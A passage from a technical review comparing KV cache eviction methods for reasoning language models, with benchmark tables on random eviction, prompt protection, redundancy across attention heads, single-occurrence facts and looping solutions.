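| R-KV | 81.0 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 90.9 | 77.9 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| TriAttention | 86.4 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| Random Attention | 87.4 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 91.0 | 80.6 |

Across all four models, a competing method was significantly more accurate than Random Attention in only 4 of 80 comparisons. TriAttention accounted for three of these, two of them on programming. Random deletion still lowered accuracy relative to a full cache, by 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B on MATH500.

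The comparison with TriAttention is the fairest, because that method also keeps the whole prompt. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the difference in score averaged zero and ranged from 2.8 points in TriAttention's favour to 2.9 points in Random Attention's. The two methods also scored similarly on mathematics and science when Wang and colleagues varied the compression from 2 to 16 times, although some prompts no longer fitted within the smallest budget.

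Skipping the scoring also saves time. When a server generated texts of about 32,000 tokens for many users at once, Random Attention produced 32% to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention, and 1.6 to 2.7 times as many as a full cache. Most of the advantage over TriAttention comes from the serving software, which pauses every user's request while it scores the cache entries for one. Scoring in the background could remove much of that advantage. For texts of 8,000 tokens, a full cache was faster than either method.

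### Keeping the prompt

SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE treat most of the prompt like the rest of the text and can evict it from the cache. Wang and colleagues found that a head kept, on average, only 11% to 22% of the prompt under SnapKV, 20% to 29% under VaSE and 26% to 67% under R-KV, depending on the model and task. Many heads had therefore lost most of the problem statement while the model was still working on the problem.

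They repeated the tests with every method keeping the whole prompt. They also included a rule that keeps only the most recent tokens.

| Method | MATH500, Qwen3-4B | With prompt kept | GPQA-Diamond, Phi-4 | With prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| Recent tokens | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
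| Random choice | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |

Keeping the prompt helped SnapKV most and R-KV least, as expected from how much of the prompt each had been evicting. With the prompt kept, the three methods that score tokens (SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE) were within 2.2 points of one another in each of Wang and colleagues' first four settings. They then tested five more settings, and none of the three methods outperformed random eviction in any of the 27 comparisons across all nine.

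The table also shows why earlier studies found that random eviction worked poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that in those studies it could delete the prompt.

Keeping the prompt and recent tokens worked nearly as well as random choice, trailing it by 1.1 to 3.1 points in the first four settings. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently proposes this rule for reasoning models, with a window of a few thousand tokens. It reports that existing models can run three times as fast with no loss of performance. The gain comes from fitting more reasoning into the same time rather than from better reasoning per token.

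*Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (Garcia, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary question answering, where the prompt is long and the answer short. Garcia tested seven eviction rules, including random deletion, on prompts of up to 1,920 tokens. When the rules did not protect the two ends of the prompt, they all produced almost useless answers, with F1 below 0.064. Reserving 10% of the cache for each end raised performance to between 69% and 90% of the full-cache level in seven models, with 256 tokens kept in the cache.

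A small check in one model suggests why attention weights alone did not protect the ends. The first token received about 75% of the attention to the start of the prompt, but the other tokens near the ends received less than half of an even share. An attention-based rule therefore keeps the first token but may well delete the instructions next to it.

Garcia's unprotected rules were simplified versions, and they collapsed completely, whereas SnapKV lost only 6 to 8 points with 128 entries per head in the earlier LongBench results. SnapKV normally keeps the end of the prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Scores still made some difference after protection, since versions of two methods that chose entries separately for each head raised F1 by a further 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 from protection itself. On texts of 64,000 tokens, protecting the ends helped only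 a little, as expected when the answer lies somewhere in the middle.

### Copies in the text and across heads

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can tolerate losing random parts of its reasoning because the cache contains the same information more than once. A model tends to repeat an intermediate result when using it, so the result appears at several positions. Each key-value head also stores its own key and value for every token. Because the tokens to delete are chosen independently for each head, a token deleted from one head may remain in another.

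To study the second kind separately, they planted a fact such as "Let zq = 4729" in reasoning that Qwen3-4B had written for MATH500 problems. After another 1,536 tokens and 15 evictions, they asked for the number. The surrounding text never repeated the fact, and they chose which heads would keep it. Qwen3-4B has eight key-value heads in each layer, and the test seems to treat heads with the same number across all layers as one head.

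| Heads that kept the fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 3% |
| Second-best single head | 1% |
| The same two heads together | 60% |
| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight heads | 99% |

Two copies together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Only three of the eight heads kept a usable trace of the fact on their own, which fits the earlier evidence that heads specialise. In this test, a fact that survived in only one head was nearly always lost in practice, although Wang and colleagues write that a token is lost only when every head drops it.

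The surviving tokens did not have to be together. When the researchers split the fact's tokens among the heads so that no head held two neighbouring tokens, the model still answered correctly 33% of the time, compared with 39% when it kept the same amount in whole sentences.

On real problems, however, keeping copies of a token in other heads made little difference. Wang and colleagues tested this by making every head keep the same randomly chosen positions, so a token deleted from one head was deleted from all of them. Qwen3-4B solved 87.1% of the MATH500 problems this way, and 87.4% when each head's positions were chosen independently. With half the budget, the figures were 78.8% and 78.9%.

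Repetition in the text is therefore the likely reason random deletion works on MATH500. In another experiment that supports this explanation, keeping random blocks of up to 64 tokens of the reasoning worked as well as keeping scattered tokens. Accuracy fell only when the blocks reached 256 tokens, which left each head with two or four blocks. But nobody measured the repetition in these solutions directly. Wang and colleagues infer it from R-KV's earlier findings and from what happens when a fact is not repeated.

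### A fact stated only once

In that last test, a passcode appeared once in the text, and the question asking for it came after 57 evictions. Each method used its own rule to select what to keep.

| Method | Passcode recovered |
|---|---|
| Random Attention | 0% |
| SnapKV | 0.4% |
| TriAttention | 1.6% |
| VaSE | 34.4% |
| R-KV | 83.6% |

Random Attention was bound to fail here because each copy of the passcode had only about a 3% chance of surviving. SnapKV failed because the model didn't need to look up the passcode until the question arrived, so recent queries had given it little attention.

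R-KV uses attention in much the same way as SnapKV, so its success probably comes from its penalty for similar keys. A passcode is unlike anything else in the cache, so it avoids the penalty. VaSE's preference for unusual value vectors doesn't depend on attention either. Neither advantage carried over to ordinary problems. On AIME, Qwen3-4B scored 11.6 points lower with R-KV than with Random Attention.

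The strength of the penalty matters too. Cai and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives most of the influence to redundancy, but Wang and colleagues used 0.5 because 0.1 scored 7 to 9 points lower on Qwen3-4B.

Counting copies may be more useful for documents, where a rule or a number often appears only once. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Small Frequency Corrections Can Change What Survives KV Cache Compression*, propose a method for this case called TwinKV, which compresses a document before anyone has asked about it. It scores entry $i$ as

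$$s_i = \lVert v_i \rVert^2 \, \log \frac{N+1}{c_i+1}$$

where $N$ is the length of the document and $c_i$ is the number of similar keys more than 32 positions away. In a document of 10,000 tokens, an entry with 99 similar keys elsewhere gets half the score of an entry with none and a value vector of the same length. TwinKV uses attention weights only to decide how many entries each head may keep.

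With half of the cache removed, four models averaged 80.8 on RULER with TwinKV and 76.0 with KeyDiff, the best of five other methods. With 75% removed, the two methods were practically equal, at 63.6 and 63.5.

In Llama-3.2-1B, adding the count raised the RULER score from 32.1 to 37.6 with 75% of the cache removed. It changed only 7% of the choices among entries outside the protected start and end, because 73% of those entries had no similar key elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the counts among the entries, the score was 30.2, so the gain depended on penalising the right entries. These tests all used fixed documents, so they don't show whether TwinKV would help a model writing a long chain of reasoning.

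*Back from the Future* (2026) tests for redundancy in another way. It runs the model over the cached text with the causal mask reversed, so that each position can attend only to later ones. If the model predicts a token well from the later text, the method treats the token as redundant and deletes its cache entry.

### Solutions that never end

A model whose cache is too small can fail by giving a wrong answer or by running on until it reaches the token limit. *EPIKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) separated these failures, which accuracy figures combine, in two smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most of the solutions that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens were stuck in loops, and doubling the limit made no significant difference to accuracy.

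In one case, the model had to find the smallest multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. It found the right answer, 2220, wrote "which is 2220" 279 times, and then repeated the digit 2 until it reached the limit.

The rule in use was Kolawole and Smith's own method with some of its parts removed. It gives each token an "epiphany score" when the model generates it, based on how sharply the residual stream changes from the previous token in two layers:

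$$s(t) = z_{10}(t) - z_{21}(t)$$

Here $z_l(t)$ is the size of the change in layer $l$ minus its average over the last 64 tokens, divided by the standard deviation. In the Llama model, a large change in layer 10 tends to mark a step that matters, while a large change in layer 21 tends to mark text the model can do without. Kolawole and Smith checked this by overwriting short stretches of reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed. By this test, changes in these layers predicted importance better than the total attention weight that H2O uses.

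The score doesn't change after the model generates the token. The full method, EpiKV, also ranks the cached tokens within each stretch of text by how much attention they receive from the last eight queries in one layer. The table shows the number of failures on 495 mathematics problems with 1,024 tokens in the cache. RaaS keeps the tokens that the model attended to most recently.

| Method | Llama-8B, unfinished | Llama-8B, wrong answer | Qwen-7B, unfinished | Qwen-7B, wrong answer |
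|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| H2O | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| Epiphany score, no recent queries | 122 | 60 | 93 | 52 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |

For most of these methods, nearly all the extra failures were solutions that never ended, and eviction barely changed the number of wrong answers. The main exception was ThinKV (not in the table), which also caused many more wrong answers.

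Equal accuracy can also hide large changes in which problems a model solves. With Llama-8B, RaaS and the full cache each failed on 149 problems, but each solved 42 that the other did not. On most of those 84 problems, the model looped with one cache and stopped with the other.

Adding attention from recent queries reduced the number of unfinished solutions from 122 to 91 in one model and from 93 to 73 in the other. This seems to conflict with Random Attention's success, because both versions of EpiKV always keep the prompt. The version with attention also fills space that the simpler version leaves empty, but filling that space according to the epiphany score usually led to more loops, so the extra entries alone don't explain the improvement.

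However, the comparison is with a fixed score, which favours the same old tokens at every eviction, even after the model has stopped using them, whereas random choice gradually evicts them. Kolawole and Smith did not test random choice with the prompt kept, so their results don't show whether attention from recent queries would work better. They also had the models always choose the most likely next token, which tends to increase repetition, while Wang and colleagues used random sampling.

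The solution lengths in Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that loops were a problem there too. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 5,300 tokens with a full cache, 7,100 with Random Attention and 14,200 with SnapKV. Part of SnapKV's increase could be due to losing the question, since the model may then be unable to tell when it has answered it.

### Uninformative weights or spare copies

When neither method protected the prompt, SnapKV, which uses attention weights to choose what to keep, did better than random choice in all four settings that Wang and colleagues tested. On MATH500 with Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 70.3, compared with 45.9 for random choice. This suggests that attention weights contain some information about what to keep. Using them apparently led SnapKV to keep some of the prompt, though not enough of it.

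When the prompt was protected from eviction, the order reversed, and SnapKV scored 1.1 to 4.5 points lower than random eviction. SnapKV's tendency to keep repeated text may be one reason, but it is probably not the only one, because R-KV penalizes repeated text and still scored lower than SnapKV in three of the four settings with the prompt protected.

Spare copies explain more of why random eviction can do little harm. Suppose the model has written "x = 12" five times and a head divides nearly all its attention among the five copies. If their value vectors are similar, the head's output is close to each of them, so deleting one copy hardly changes the output, even if its weight is large. The weight correctly shows that the head uses the information, but not that its output depends on this particular copy. An eviction rule can therefore ignore the weights with little effect, as long as some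 of the copies survive.

The passcode has no spare copies, and past attention weights don't show that the model will need a fact it hasn't used for a long time. The weights also help little with facts the model keeps using, because it usually restates them, so it matters little which copy is kept.

Attention could still be useful between these extremes, for facts that the model uses repeatedly without writing them down again. This may happen in programming, where code often defines a name once and uses it much later. That would fit TriAttention's lead of 2.3 and 2.8 points on LiveCodeBench in the two larger Qwen3 models, but Wang and colleagues have not tested this explanation. They also have not measured how often a model uses a value that it last stated more than a full budget of tokens earlier. They expect this to be rare in mathematics but common for agents that read something once and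 use it much later, and they advise against random eviction for such agents. As a compromise, they suggest reserving a few places in each head for unusual entries and filling the rest at random, but they have not tried it.
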